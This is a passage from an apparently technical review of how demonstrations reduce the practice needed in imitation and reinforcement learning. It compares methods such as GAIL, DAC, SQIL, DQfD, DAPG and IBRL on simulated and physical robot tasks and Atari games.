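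A different method worked best with machine-made demonstrations. On a cube-lifting task with machine data, BCQ, a reinforcement learning method that uses only recorded data, succeeded 91% of the time and the plain clone 65%. On the nut task with human recordings, the clone succeeded 79% of the time and BCQ 50%. The machine data came from reinforcement learning agents at every stage of training, including bad ones, so the difference could be due to the task, the use of machine demonstrators, or the
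poor quality of some demonstrations.

Mandlekar and colleagues could produce machine-generated data for only two tasks, because their reinforcement learning algorithm failed on the others even after substantial tuning. One of those others was the nut task, which a policy trained on 200 human demonstrations could do. A current reinforcement learning agent might do better.

A demonstrator's usefulness can depend on how predictable it is as well as how skilled. Xu and colleagues compared a cautious scripted expert, which realigned the peg at the hole before inserting it, with a direct one that pushed it straight in. With 5 mm of clearance, the cautious expert succeeded about 98% of the time and the direct one about 50%. Yet clones of the direct expert, trained only on its successes, could manage tighter fits than clones of the cautious one. The cautious expert was harder to predict because it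 sometimes realigned and sometimes pushed in situations that looked the same. The direct expert needs about two attempts for every usable recording, which matters if the expert is a person.

### Low prediction error and poor success

Failure can be hard to spot without running the robot. The usual check on a cloned policy is how well it predicts the expert's actions in demonstrations kept out of training. In Cowling's study, a diffusion policy had the lowest error on this test but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never moved from its starting position.

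The recordings began with a short pause before the operator moved. The correct action during the pause was to stay still, so a policy that never moved got those moments right. The problem couldn't be detected from the held-out demonstrations, because the operator eventually moved in every one. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while the prediction error got slightly worse. The room was also darker during the tests than during recording, and the original policy started more often in brighter light.

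Some of the mismatch comes from the measurement, because predictions further into the future are less accurate, and Cowling scored the diffusion policy over 24 steps and ACT over 100. But two other models, both scored over 50 steps, had nearly equal errors but success rates of 38% and 73%. Almost all of that gap came from attempts in which the arm didn't start moving, and the two models succeeded about equally often when it did.

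Foster and colleagues found that prediction error tracked reward closely in Walker2d when they used the logarithmic loss, and less closely when they used squared error. In Cowling's data, versions of the same model with lower error succeeded more often, but only because both error and success improved with more demonstrations. Among versions trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict which would succeed more often.

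## Imitating the expert through practice without a reward

Behaviour cloning doesn't use the outcomes of the policy's actions, so the policy can't learn from its own mistakes. Adversarial imitation lets it do so through practice, which requires environment steps.

### How GAIL works

GAIL starts with a few demonstrations, an untrained policy and an untrained classifier, and then works in rounds. In each round, the policy practises for a fixed number of steps, which Ho and Ermon set at 50,000 for most of their simulated robots. The classifier then takes one training step towards telling the state-action pairs in this batch from those in the demonstrations. Its output D(s, a) is close to 1 if the pair looks like the expert's and close to 0 if it looks like the learner's. Each pair in the batch receives the reward

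r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a))

Finally, GAIL updates the policy once with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. It then discards the batch and starts the next round.

Suppose the expert's behaviour includes a certain state-action pair with frequency e, and the learner's includes it with frequency l. An ideal classifier would output

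D = e / (e + l)

If the pair is twice as common in the expert's behaviour as in the learner's, D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. If it is equally common in both, the reward is 0.69, and if the expert never does it, the reward is 0. The learner therefore gains by doing more of whatever it does less often than the expert. Because the frequencies cover states as well as actions, a hand that has drifted left of the door handle earns little until it returns to where the expert would be.

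Once the learner matches the expert everywhere, every pair receives a reward of 0.69, so no change in behaviour would increase the reward. Ho and Ermon prove that, with an ideal classifier, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two sets of frequencies. GAIL cannot detect whether some other behaviour would be better than the expert's.

### Few demonstrations and a great deal of practice

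GAIL needed very few demonstrations. The table gives some of Ho and Ermon's results, with scores in each task's own units.

| Task | Demonstrations | GAIL's practice (environment steps) | Cloning's score | GAIL's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 25 million | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 25 million | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 25 million | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
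| Humanoid | 80 | 75 million | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | 10 million | −11 | −67 | −4 |

Cloning made better use of the demonstrations than GAIL only on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. GAIL's advantage on the other tasks is partly due to how Ho and Ermon prepared the data. They kept one step in 20, so each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used the same procedure in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and explain that it makes the task harder. They write that cloning is competitive with GAIL when the recordings are complete. Four thinned demonstrations contain about 200 pairs, but the expert had to take about 4,000 steps to produce them.

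The more important result for sample efficiency is the amount of practice. Ho and Ermon trained their experts with TRPO on the true reward, so their experiment has the same reinforcement learning algorithm on both sides. They report that the practice GAIL needed was "comparable to the number needed for TRPO to train the expert policies". The saving ratio was therefore about 1, or about 0.5 if the expert's training counts as a cost. (They don't give the experts' step counts, so a more exact ratio isn't possible.)

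This is not very surprising, because the demonstrations affect GAIL's policy only through the learned reward. TRPO still has to estimate from noisy batches which actions led to higher rewards, and it uses each batch only once. Most of these tasks also already had a dense true reward, so GAIL replaced one source of frequent feedback with another.

Ho and Ermon suggested that GAIL would learn much faster if its policy started as a clone of the expert. Orsini and colleagues later tested this. According to Yin and colleagues' summary of the result, adversarial training corrupts what the clone has learned, so the early advantage is lost. A likely reason is that the policy is trained on the classifier's first rewards, which are close to meaningless.

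### Reusing old practice

The obvious way to reduce the amount of practice needed is to reuse the data from earlier attempts. Blondé and Kalousis (2019), in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, and Kostrikov and colleagues independently did this by replacing TRPO with off-policy algorithms.

Reusing experience is more complicated here than with a true reward, because the classifier keeps changing and stored rewards can become out of date. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) recalculates the reward with the latest classifier whenever it draws a step from the buffer. The classifier also trains on the buffer, so it compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies instead of the current one. In principle, the old steps should be weighted to correct for this. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because they are hard to estimate, and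 found that the algorithm worked well without them.

In tests comparing it with DAC, GAIL took up to 25 million steps of practice, or about 10 million on one task when PPO replaced TRPO. DAC needed fewer steps by a factor of 10 on average, and it was ahead of GAIL on every task within the first million steps. Blondé and Kalousis report that SAM needed one to two orders of magnitude fewer steps than GAIL on five tasks, though SAM generally took longer in clock time because it did more computing per step.

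A similar change produced an even larger reduction in inverse reinforcement learning. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to walk through crowds using recordings of pedestrians. Their method, ReplayIRL, assumes that the probability of a path τ depends on its total reward R(τ):

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible path, and a program has to estimate it from samples. An older method, det-MEDIRL, has the robot walk new paths each time it updates the reward. ReplayIRL instead uses 16 old paths from the replay buffer and 16 pedestrian paths, so it can update the reward without new practice. Its paths resembled the pedestrians' after about 100,000 environment steps, whereas det-MEDIRL had only begun to converge after 10 million. Both methods trained the policy with soft actor-critic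 (SAC), so the difference comes from how they estimate the reward.

### Doing without the classifier

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) removes the classifier. It puts the demonstrations in the replay buffer with a reward of 1 for every step, gives every step of the agent's own practice a reward of 0, and draws half of each training batch from each source. Q-learning passes the value of a demonstrated state back to actions that lead to it from unfamiliar states, so the agent learns to return to demonstrated states.

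SQIL gives the learner a reward of 0 even when it copies the expert perfectly, but the same state-action pair also appears in the demonstrations with a reward of 1. Ciosek points out that the pair's average reward is therefore e / (e + l), where e and l are how often it appears in the expert's and the learner's data, and that GAIL's ideal classifier would output the same number. SQIL gets this number by averaging, without training a second network. The incentive to copy the expert weakens as the learner improves and adds more expert-like steps with a reward of 0, although drawing half of every batch from the demonstrations limits the effect.

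Reddy and colleagues also ran a test that isolates the effect of practice. In Lunar Lander, a game in which a small spacecraft must land on a target, they started the learner either where the expert had started or somewhere the expert had never been.

| Method | Success from the expert's start | Success from a new start |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 93% | 7% |
| SQIL without any practice | 87% | 12% |
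| SQIL with practice by a random policy | 82% | 47% |
| GAIL | 93% | 67% |
| SQIL | 88% | 89% |
| Expert | 89% | 93% |

Practice did not help from the familiar start, where cloning did as well as any other method without using any environment steps. From the new start, practice accounted for most of the difference in performance, but the learner had to practice with its own policy, since random movement rarely reaches the states that a half-trained policy gets into. How much practice helps imitation therefore depends heavily on how far the learner's situations differ from the recorded ones.

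Ciosek simplified the reward further. In the basic version, which stays fixed during training, a state-action pair earns 1 if it appears in the demonstrations and 0 otherwise. Where actions are continuous, an exact match is practically impossible, so the reward is 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated pair. Ciosek proves that an agent that maximises the basic reward comes close to the expert, given enough data and a deterministic expert. The expert must be deterministic because a fixed reward always has a deterministic best policy, so an agent can't learn from it to vary its actions as a random expert does.

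Ciosek ran GAIL, SQIL, the fixed reward and GMMIL (which replaces the classifier with a statistical distance) with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, SAC. With 16 demonstrations, all four learned at similar speeds on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, and the fixed reward was faster on Ant. How a method made its reward from the demonstrations mattered little on these tasks. The underlying reinforcement learning algorithm probably has more influence on how much practice is needed.

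The reward can matter much more when the agent learns from images. Reddy and colleagues trained GAIL and SQIL with the same Q-learning algorithm on a car racing game. SQIL scored 704 points, matching the expert, and behavioral cloning scored 698. GAIL scored −66, about the same as random driving, apparently because its classifier could not learn a useful reward from the images.

### Planning towards the expert's behaviour

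EfficientImitate, from Yin and colleagues, combines a classifier with a learned world model. It plans much as EfficientZero V2 does, but searches for the actions that will look most like the expert's over several steps. At each point in the search, it considers 16 candidate actions, about a quarter of which come from a cloned policy. This is better than starting training from the clone, because the clone's actions stay available throughout training and the search can reject them when they are wrong.

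The following scores are from the DeepMind Control Suite, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The learner had 20 demonstrations for Humanoid and Reacher and 5 for the other tasks.

| Task | Environment steps | Cloning (no practice) | DAC | SQIL | EfficientImitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 50,000 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah | 50,000 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
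| Walker | 50,000 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 1.03 |
| Hopper | 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Humanoid | 500,000 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

DAC reached the expert's level on most of the suite's tasks with about 200,000 steps, so it scored low here mainly because it had too few steps. But cloning, which involves no practice, still beat it on seven of the eight tasks in the full comparison. EfficientImitate used 20,000 steps on Walker and Cheetah, about a tenth of DAC's 200,000.

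Both the planning and the cloned suggestions contributed. Without the suggestions, the agent needed twice as much practice on Walker and Cheetah and got stuck on Humanoid and Hopper. When Yin and colleagues cut the search from 50 simulated sequences to 5, the average score on three tasks fell by 27%.

### Comparison with reward-trained agents

GAIL needed tens of millions of steps of practice to learn simple simulated locomotion, while EfficientImitate needed tens of thousands, although the two used different versions of the tasks. Reward-based learning also improved over the same years, so this thousandfold drop doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations. A fair test needs a reward-trained agent with the same underlying algorithm, and three of the studies come reasonably close to that.

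| Study | Algorithm on both sides | Practice by imitation | Practice with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon | TRPO | 25 million steps on Hopper | "Comparable" |
| Ciosek | SAC | 500,000 steps | 2 million steps, the expert's full training |
| Baghi and Dudek | SAC | About 100,000 steps | 400,000 training iterations without success |

The apparent fourfold saving in Ciosek's figures is measured against the 2 million steps at which the expert's training stopped. The expert may have needed far fewer steps to reach the score that the imitators later matched, but the study doesn't show when it first did so.

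Baghi and Dudek's result looks more favourable still, since the reward-trained agent never learned to walk through a crowd without collisions. But nobody knows the true reward for walking politely, so they wrote one by hand. As printed, it gives a large penalty for a collision and also subtracts 0.01 times the robot's distance to the nearest pedestrian whenever that distance is under 40 centimetres. A robot just under 40 centimetres away therefore loses about twice as much as one 20 centimetres away, although the closer robot should lose more. This may be a misprint, but the comparison mostly shows how hard it is to write such a reward, rather than how much practice a good one would require.

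The off-policy methods have no such comparison. Kostrikov and colleagues compared DAC only with cloning and GAIL. DAC runs on TD3, an off-policy algorithm, and takes about a million steps, which is also the usual training length for reward-trained agents on the same tasks. Most of its tenfold improvement in sample efficiency over GAIL therefore probably comes from using TD3 instead of TRPO, which would also have helped an agent trained on the true reward. Blondé and Kalousis compared SAM only with GAIL. Their experts trained for 10 million steps, but with PPO, so that number can't serve as a baseline for SAM.

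EfficientImitate has the strongest case for a real saving in samples, because 20,000 steps is very few even for a modern planner trained on reward. But Yin and colleagues compared it only with other imitation methods and did not run the simple experiment of training the same planner on the true reward.

So far, newer adversarial imitation methods have clearly needed less practice than older ones, but in the only direct comparison, imitation took about as much practice as learning from the reward. The benefit may be larger on other tasks. In theory, demonstrations reduce practice the most when the true reward is sparse, and a classifier could give partial credit for a hand that approaches the door handle as the expert did. Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on suitable tasks, in which a simulated robot arm reached for a block or pushed one block against another, and they measured success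 with a sparse reward. DAC learned these tasks quickly from human demonstrations, but they did not compare it with an agent trained on the sparse reward.

### Starting from the expert's states

If the learner has never come near the handle, an ideal classifier gives every step of its practice a reward of 0, so the learner is in the same position as an agent with a sparse reward. Real classifiers usually avoid this, because a network that generalises gives slightly higher scores to states that slightly resemble the expert's. But the learner may still have to search for a long time.

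Resetting the learner to states the expert visited removes much of this search. In the door task, some attempts would begin with the hand already on the handle and others with the latch already turned. The learner can first practise the end of the task, where it only has to pull the door open, and then work on earlier stages with a policy that can already finish. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* proves that these resets can avoid a search that grows exponentially with the horizon.

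SQIL gets part of this benefit without resets because it replays the demonstrated steps from its buffer and learns their value before reaching them itself. However, those steps contain only the expert's actions. To find out what happens if it pulls the handle too early, the learner has to reach that point and try it, which requires either a long search or a reset.

### Recordings without actions

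Videos show what an expert did but not the commands sent to the joints, so a learner can't clone them directly. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, use practice to fill in the missing actions. Their agent first moves at random and records what each action does. It then trains an *inverse dynamics model*, which estimates

P(a | s, s′)

the probability that action a was responsible for a change from state s to state s′. When a demonstration arrives, the model supplies the most likely action for each pair of successive states, and the agent clones the result as if the expert had recorded it.

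The model uses only the part of the state that belongs to the agent's own body. A robot hand can therefore learn which commands bend which fingers without practising on a door, and later use the same model for doors, hammers and pens. For this reason, Torabi and colleagues count practice before and after the demonstration separately, and aim to minimise the practice after it. In their simulated tests, the method performed about as well as GAIL and learned faster once the demonstrations were available.

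Whether this approach saves practice overall depends on how many tasks share the model. If an agent spends a million steps on random movement and then learns 20 tasks from videos, the practice averages 50,000 steps per task, compared with a million if it learns only one.

Random movement also leaves gaps in the model's training data. A hand moving at random seldom grips anything, so the model has few examples of how the fingers respond when they press on a handle. A second version of the method runs the cloned policy, retrains the model on what happened, infers the expert's actions again and repeats. If the initial practice took 100,000 steps and each of 10 repetitions takes 1% of that, the refinement adds only 10,000 steps, and it collects them in situations that matter for the task.

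ReplayIRL also learns without the expert's actions, because nobody can record a pedestrian's internal motor commands. It does not try to infer these actions, and its reward depends only on states. Where its formulas require the probability of a pedestrian's action, Baghi and Dudek use a constant, which they describe as a crude approximation but found sufficient for training. The robot then has to learn by practice which of its own actions produce paths similar to the pedestrians'.

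### Design choices and human demonstrations

Adversarial imitation has many moving parts, and a detail that looks minor can decide whether it works. Kostrikov and colleagues analyse one such detail, the form of the reward. Suppose the expert turns the latch and pulls the door open, while the learner turns the latch, lets it spring back, turns it again and only then pulls. Turning makes up half of the actions in both cases, so it earns 0.69 each time. Pulling makes up half of the expert's actions but a quarter of the learner's, so it earns 1.10. Letting go earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total returns are

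expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

learner: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

GAIL's reward is never negative and stops when the task is finished, so the learner scores higher by wasting time. DAC corrects this by treating the end of an attempt as a separate state that the classifier can also reward. Without this correction, the agent failed completely on the robot arm tasks, even with 600 human demonstrations.

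The same flaw can make a method look better than it is on other tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues found that on Hopper, an agent given a constant reward, and so no information from the demonstrations, outscored cloning. In Breakout, where the experimenters ended an attempt at each lost life, Reddy and colleagues found that GAIL beat SQIL when the flaw was present but lost to SQIL after they corrected it.

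Orsini and colleagues examined such choices systematically by training more than 500,000 agents. Their warning that trained agents are a poor substitute for human demonstrators applies to most of the savings described here. TRPO, PPO or SAC agents supplied the demonstrations for GAIL, SAM, Ciosek's comparison and EfficientImitate. A trained agent tends to solve a task in much the same way every time, whereas people hesitate, vary their approach and make mistakes. A classifier can learn to treat all of these human habits as signs of expertise. DAC imitated trained agents on locomotion tasks with 4 demonstrations and people on robot arm tasks with 600. The ratio of 150 does not measure the difference between learning from agents and learning from people, because the tasks were different and Kostrikov and colleagues did not test how few human recordings would have been enough. Still, 4 would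 be an optimistic number to plan for with a human expert.

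## Adding demonstrations to reward-based learning

In adversarial imitation, the agent doesn't see the true reward, so practice can bring its behavior closer to the expert's but can't reveal when a different behavior would work better. Where a reward is available, the agent can learn from both the reward and the demonstrations. When the task is opening a door, for example, it can learn roughly how to move from the demonstrations and use the reward to tell whether the door opened.

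### Ways to combine the two signals

*Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (Pshikhachev, Egorov and colleagues, 2022) groups the methods by whether demonstrations enter the agent's initial policy, its replay buffer, or the objective it optimises. If the environment can be reset to demonstrated states, the agent can also start its attempts from them.

The simplest option is to start from a cloned policy. The hand then reaches for the handle from its first attempt, so it has some chance of success even with a sparse reward. However, many algorithms also train a network to estimate the value of actions. That network starts out random, and training on its early estimates can quickly ruin a good cloned policy.

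Adding demonstrations to the replay buffer helps the agent learn to estimate values. This requires an off-policy algorithm and recordings that include the reward at the end of the task. From these recordings, the agent can learn that a turned latch is valuable before it has ever turned one.

The third option is to add an imitation term to the training loss:

total loss = loss from the reward + λ × loss from disagreeing with the expert

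The weight λ usually shrinks during training, because a constant pull towards the expert's actions can stop the agent from improving on them. The penalty in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* for deviating from the cloned policy is a version of this pull with a theoretical guarantee.

Pshikhachev and colleagues avoid having to choose a schedule. Their agent learns from a stored step only to the extent that

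max(R − V(s), 0)

is above zero, where R is the return that followed the step and V(s) is the return the agent now expects from that state. A demonstration that earned 0.6 teaches an agent that expects 0.2, but an agent that expects 0.8 ignores it. The drawback is that a recording with no reward in it carries little weight. If the task is to stack three cubes, the agent may ignore a demonstration of stacking two.

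### DQfD on 42 Atari games

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known test on games. A person played each of 42 Atari games three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded transitions per game. At the usual 15 decisions a second, that is about 6 to 84 minutes of play.

Their agent, DQfD, first trains on the recordings alone for 750,000 updates. It then practises, keeps the recordings in its replay buffer permanently, and draws on them more often than it would by chance. It also has an imitation term, which is needed because a recording shows only one action in each state. An Atari agent can choose from up to 18 actions, and the network's values for the other 17 are guesses. Since Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions, it would pick the highest guess and pass it back to earlier states. DQfD prevents this with the loss

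max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, expert's action)

where m(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for every other. If the expert's action has a value of 2.0 and an untried action has a guessed value of 2.5, the loss is 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3. It reaches zero only when every other action is at least 0.8 below the expert's.

In the first million steps, DQfD scored higher on 41 of the 42 games than its baseline, PDD DQN, an improved DQN without demonstrations. This is a weak test of learning speed, because DQfD had already made 750,000 updates when the baseline was still a random network. On average, the baseline took 83 million steps to catch up. DQfD had also trained for 83 million steps by then, so this figure doesn't measure how many steps DQfD saved. The saving ratio is unknown because Hester and colleagues publish learning curves rather than the steps needed to reach a given score. Their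 "steps" are probably frames, since they compare 200 million steps with agents trained for 200 million frames. If so, the baseline caught up after about 21 million decisions.

Hester and colleagues list six differences between the two agents: the demonstrations, the pretraining, the imitation term, a penalty on large network weights, a bonus that makes the agent replay demonstrations more often, and returns calculated over ten steps instead of one. They also gave the baseline the ten-step returns, so five differences remain. All of these involve the demonstrations except the penalty on large weights, which might have helped the baseline too.

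DQfD beat the best demonstration in 14 games and the worst in 29. Its final scores were less impressive than its early ones. Taking each agent's best stretch of 3 million steps, the baseline finished ahead in 22 of the 42 games, although some of the gaps were tiny. A few games show how varied the results were:

| Game | Best demonstration | Cloning only | Baseline | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
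| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |
| Pong | 0 | −20.4 | 16.7 | 10.7 |

Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest case of demonstrations and reward working together. Learning from reward alone scored almost nothing, imitation alone scored 576 points, and DQfD, which combines the two, scored eight times that, though still only 13% of the best demonstration's score. In Private Eye, imitation alone did as well as DQfD, so learning from reward added nothing to the score. The demonstrations were still essential, and would be today, since EfficientZero V2 scored only about 100 points on that game without them.

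In Road Runner, agents learn to exploit the scoring in a way that people don't. The demonstrations didn't show this strategy, but they helped DQfD progress towards it faster at first. DQfD outscored the other agent for the first 36 million steps, after which the two scored about the same, both far above the person.

### DAPG and its savings

Experiments with robot hands provide a better measure of the saving, because Rajeswaran and colleagues report how many training rounds each method needed to succeed in 90% of attempts. Their method, DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient), first trains a policy to imitate 25 demonstrations, then improves it using a policy gradient with an added imitation term. The term's weight falls by 5% each round, reaching 7% of its initial value after 52 rounds.

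The clones usually failed without further practice. In a hammering task, the clone could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. This is why the method keeps the imitation term during practice. Once the agent can hold the hammer reliably, it can learn from the part of the demonstrations that shows how to swing it.

Each round consisted of 200 two-second attempts, or 6 minutes 40 seconds of movement. DAPG received only a sparse reward. The baseline used the same policy gradient algorithm without demonstrations, once with a shaped reward and once with a sparse one.

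| Task | DAPG, sparse reward | Baseline, shaped reward | Baseline, sparse reward | Saving ratio against the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball to a target | 52 rounds | 880 rounds | No success | 17 |
| Hammer a nail | 55 | 448 | No success | 8.1 |
| Open the door | 42 | 146 | No success | 3.5 |
| Turn a pen | 30 | 864 | 2,900 | 29 |

Learning to move the ball took 5.8 hours of movement with demonstrations and 98 hours without. Rajeswaran and colleagues write that DAPG learned this task "almost 30 times" faster, but the ratio from their figures is 17. Only the pen-turning task has a ratio near 30. DAPG learned it 29 times faster than learning without demonstrations from the shaped reward, and 97 times faster than from the sparse one.

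The pen result is also the hardest to interpret, because no person demonstrated the task. Virtual reality gave the operators no sense of touch, so Rajeswaran and colleagues instead recorded an expert they had trained by reinforcement learning on a shaped reward. They say only that it trained for many rounds. If it needed the same 864 rounds as the baseline, the method with demonstrations took 894 rounds including the expert's training, and its saving ratio falls from 29 to 0.97 against the shaped reward and from 97 to 3.2 against the sparse reward.

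For the three tasks with human demonstrations, counting the demonstrations as practice barely changes the comparison. If a demonstration is about as long as a practice attempt, 25 of them equal an eighth of one round. Even if each expert step counts as 50 practice steps, they add only about six rounds, and the ratio for moving the ball falls from 17 to 15. On average, each demonstration saved about 6,600 practice attempts on the ball task and about 830 on the door task.

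The door task has a low ratio because the baseline did well there, helped by the hints someone wrote into its shaped reward. Those hints also give the agent human knowledge, so clumsier ones would have made DAPG's demonstrations look better. When the baseline had the same sparse reward as DAPG, it never succeeded on any of the three tasks, so the ratio has no upper limit. This matches the theoretical prediction that demonstrations save the most samples when the reward gives no partial credit.

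Both sides of the comparison also use an algorithm that discards each batch of experience after one update. A modern off-policy baseline might need much less practice, although DDPG, the off-policy algorithm that Rajeswaran and colleagues tried, failed even with the shaped rewards and a lot of tuning.

### A smaller saving on physical hands

A year later, in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, some of the same researchers ran DAPG on a physical three-fingered hand. They recorded 20 demonstrations per task by moving its fingers manually, and counted a task as learned once the policy succeeded in all ten tests.

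| Task | Without demonstrations | With 20 demonstrations | Saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a valve | 7.4 hours | 3.0 hours | 2.5 |
| Flip a box | 4.1 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.7 |
| Open a door | 15.6 hours | Not reported | |

The researchers describe this as a twofold speed-up, far below the ratios in simulation. The difference probably has more to do with the reward and the demonstrations than with the hardware. The valve and box tasks have a dense reward, which rises as the object turns towards its target, so even an untrained hand gets useful feedback. The demonstrations were also slow and clumsy. Demonstrations might have helped most on the door task, which took longest to learn and gave a useful reward only once the door moved, but it is the only task without a DAPG result.

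A ratio of 2.5 can still be worthwhile. Each valve demonstration saved about 13 minutes of practice on the robot, and each box demonstration saved about 8 minutes. Moving the fingers through the task once would take far less time.

### Which combination learns fastest

By 2026 there were dozens of ways to combine demonstrations with a reward. Bhatt and colleagues compared many of them on the ManiSkill robot tasks. They grouped the methods by whether the agent trains directly on the recorded data, starts from networks pretrained on it, or uses a separate cloned policy when choosing its actions. They then tested combinations of all three.

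One of the simplest methods learned fastest. It kept demonstrations in the replay buffer, started from a cloned policy, and used a value network with no pretraining. Methods that first learned values from the recordings by offline reinforcement learning did worse in most combinations. These methods are designed to underestimate the value of actions that the recordings don't contain, and their estimates can end up far too low overall. Suppose the best action is worth 10 but pretraining puts it at 4. When the agent tries a mediocre action and finds that it is worth 6, that action looks better than the best one. The agent then has to correct all its estimates before it can make progress, which takes extra practice.

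The result has limits. Bhatt and colleagues score each method by the area under its learning curve, rescaled for each task, which ranks the methods but doesn't show how many times fewer samples one needs than another. The buffer methods also made five updates per step, while the baseline made one. The ranking changed with difficulty too. On tasks that took the baseline longer to learn, filling the buffer helped less, while an imitation term and some forms of value pretraining helped more. Results from pushing and lifting cubes may therefore not carry over to harder tasks.

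In 2017, Hester and colleagues also found that filling the buffer wasn't enough. Methods that only put the recordings in the buffer did much worse than DQfD on the two games where they tested this, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. The algorithm that fills the buffer has improved since then. Bhatt and colleagues followed RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), a 2023 method that draws half of every training batch from the recordings and half from the agent's own practice. RLPD trains several value networks, and Bhatt and colleagues' version takes the lower of two estimates chosen at random. This makes an inflated guess about an untried action less likely to spread, which is probably why RLPD works without DQfD's margin. The data also differed, since the ManiSkill agents had thousands of machine-made demonstrations and a dense reward.

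Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, keep the clone as a separate adviser. In every state, their agent (IBRL) considers one action from the clone and one from the policy it is training, and takes whichever has the higher estimated value. It makes the same choice when it calculates its training targets:

r + γ · max(Q(s′, clone's action), Q(s′, learner's action))

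Early on, the agent usually chooses the clone's action, so it acts sensibly and its estimates assume that it will continue to do so. As the learner improves, the agent chooses the learner's actions more often, without a preset schedule. Practice never changes the clone, so its behavior can't be forgotten. The clone can also use a different kind of network from the learner. Hu and colleagues found that a deep image network was best for cloning but did badly in reinforcement learning, where a shallow one was better.

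"Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning" compared IBRL with RLPD and with a method that starts from a policy cloned from the demonstrations and adds an imitation term, all with a sparse reward. With three scripted demonstrations of some easy simulated tasks, IBRL and the imitation-term method both solved every task within 40,000 steps. The differences were larger on robomimic's task of fitting a nut on a rod, which reinforcement learning without demonstrations had failed to solve. With 50 human demonstrations and camera images, IBRL solved it within 500,000 steps, while the other two methods stayed below 60% success.

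Part of IBRL's lead came from a technique that doesn't use demonstrations: randomly switching off parts of the policy network during training to reduce overfitting. When Hu and colleagues added this technique to the other two methods, both improved greatly on the version of the task without images but still learned more slowly than IBRL.

The hardest task on a physical robot was hanging a cloth on a hook. A policy cloned from 30 demonstrations succeeded in 65% of tests. After 30,000 steps, or two hours including resets, IBRL succeeded in 85%, while the other two methods reached only 15% and 35%, worse than plain cloning. Each policy was tested 20 times, so IBRL's lead over the cloned policy is four successes and could be luck, but its lead over the other two methods is much more convincing.

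Practice helped most in situations the demonstrations did not cover. In a block-lifting task, Hu and colleagues placed the block at the edge of the camera's view, where it had never been in the demonstrations. The clone failed every time, while IBRL succeeded in 95% of tests.

### Practising backwards from the goal

A *reverse curriculum* starts each attempt from a state in a demonstration, first near the end of the task and then progressively earlier. In the binary tree with 20 levels, if only one leaf gives a reward, an agent that always starts at the root needs 262,144 attempts on average to find it. With a reverse curriculum, the agent first starts one decision above that leaf and needs at most two attempts. It then moves up one level at a time, with only one new decision to learn at each level, and learns the whole path from the root in at most 38 attempts.

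*FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) applies the idea to 14 simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards and one demonstration each. Whenever the agent succeeds in ten consecutive attempts from the current starting point, that point moves four steps earlier in the demonstration. Once the agent can complete the whole task from the demonstration's starting position, a *forward curriculum* adds other starting positions. The agent trains most from positions where it sometimes succeeds, less from those where it never does, and least from those it has mastered.

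FlashRFCL was the only method in the comparison to reach nearly 100% average success within an hour from a single demonstration. It performed almost as well when Choi and colleagues removed the expert's actions from the recording and kept only the states. The demonstration was therefore mainly useful for supplying starting points.

This saves many demonstrations, but not necessarily environment steps. Choi and colleagues measure wall-clock time, which they reduce by running 1,024 simulated environments at once. FlashRFCL makes eight updates per 1,024 environment steps, whereas BBF, the Atari agent designed to use little data, makes eight per step. Choi and colleagues note that adding parallel environments generally makes each step less useful, although it sometimes helped on two harder tasks. The method also depends on resets, so a physical robot would have to use a policy trained in simulation.

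### Physical robots and human corrections

When a physical robot gets stuck, a person can take over the controls, which works much like a reset. HIL-SERL, introduced by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, relies on these interventions. An operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and corrects it with a 3D mouse. The learner is a version of RLPD, with a sparse reward from a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete.

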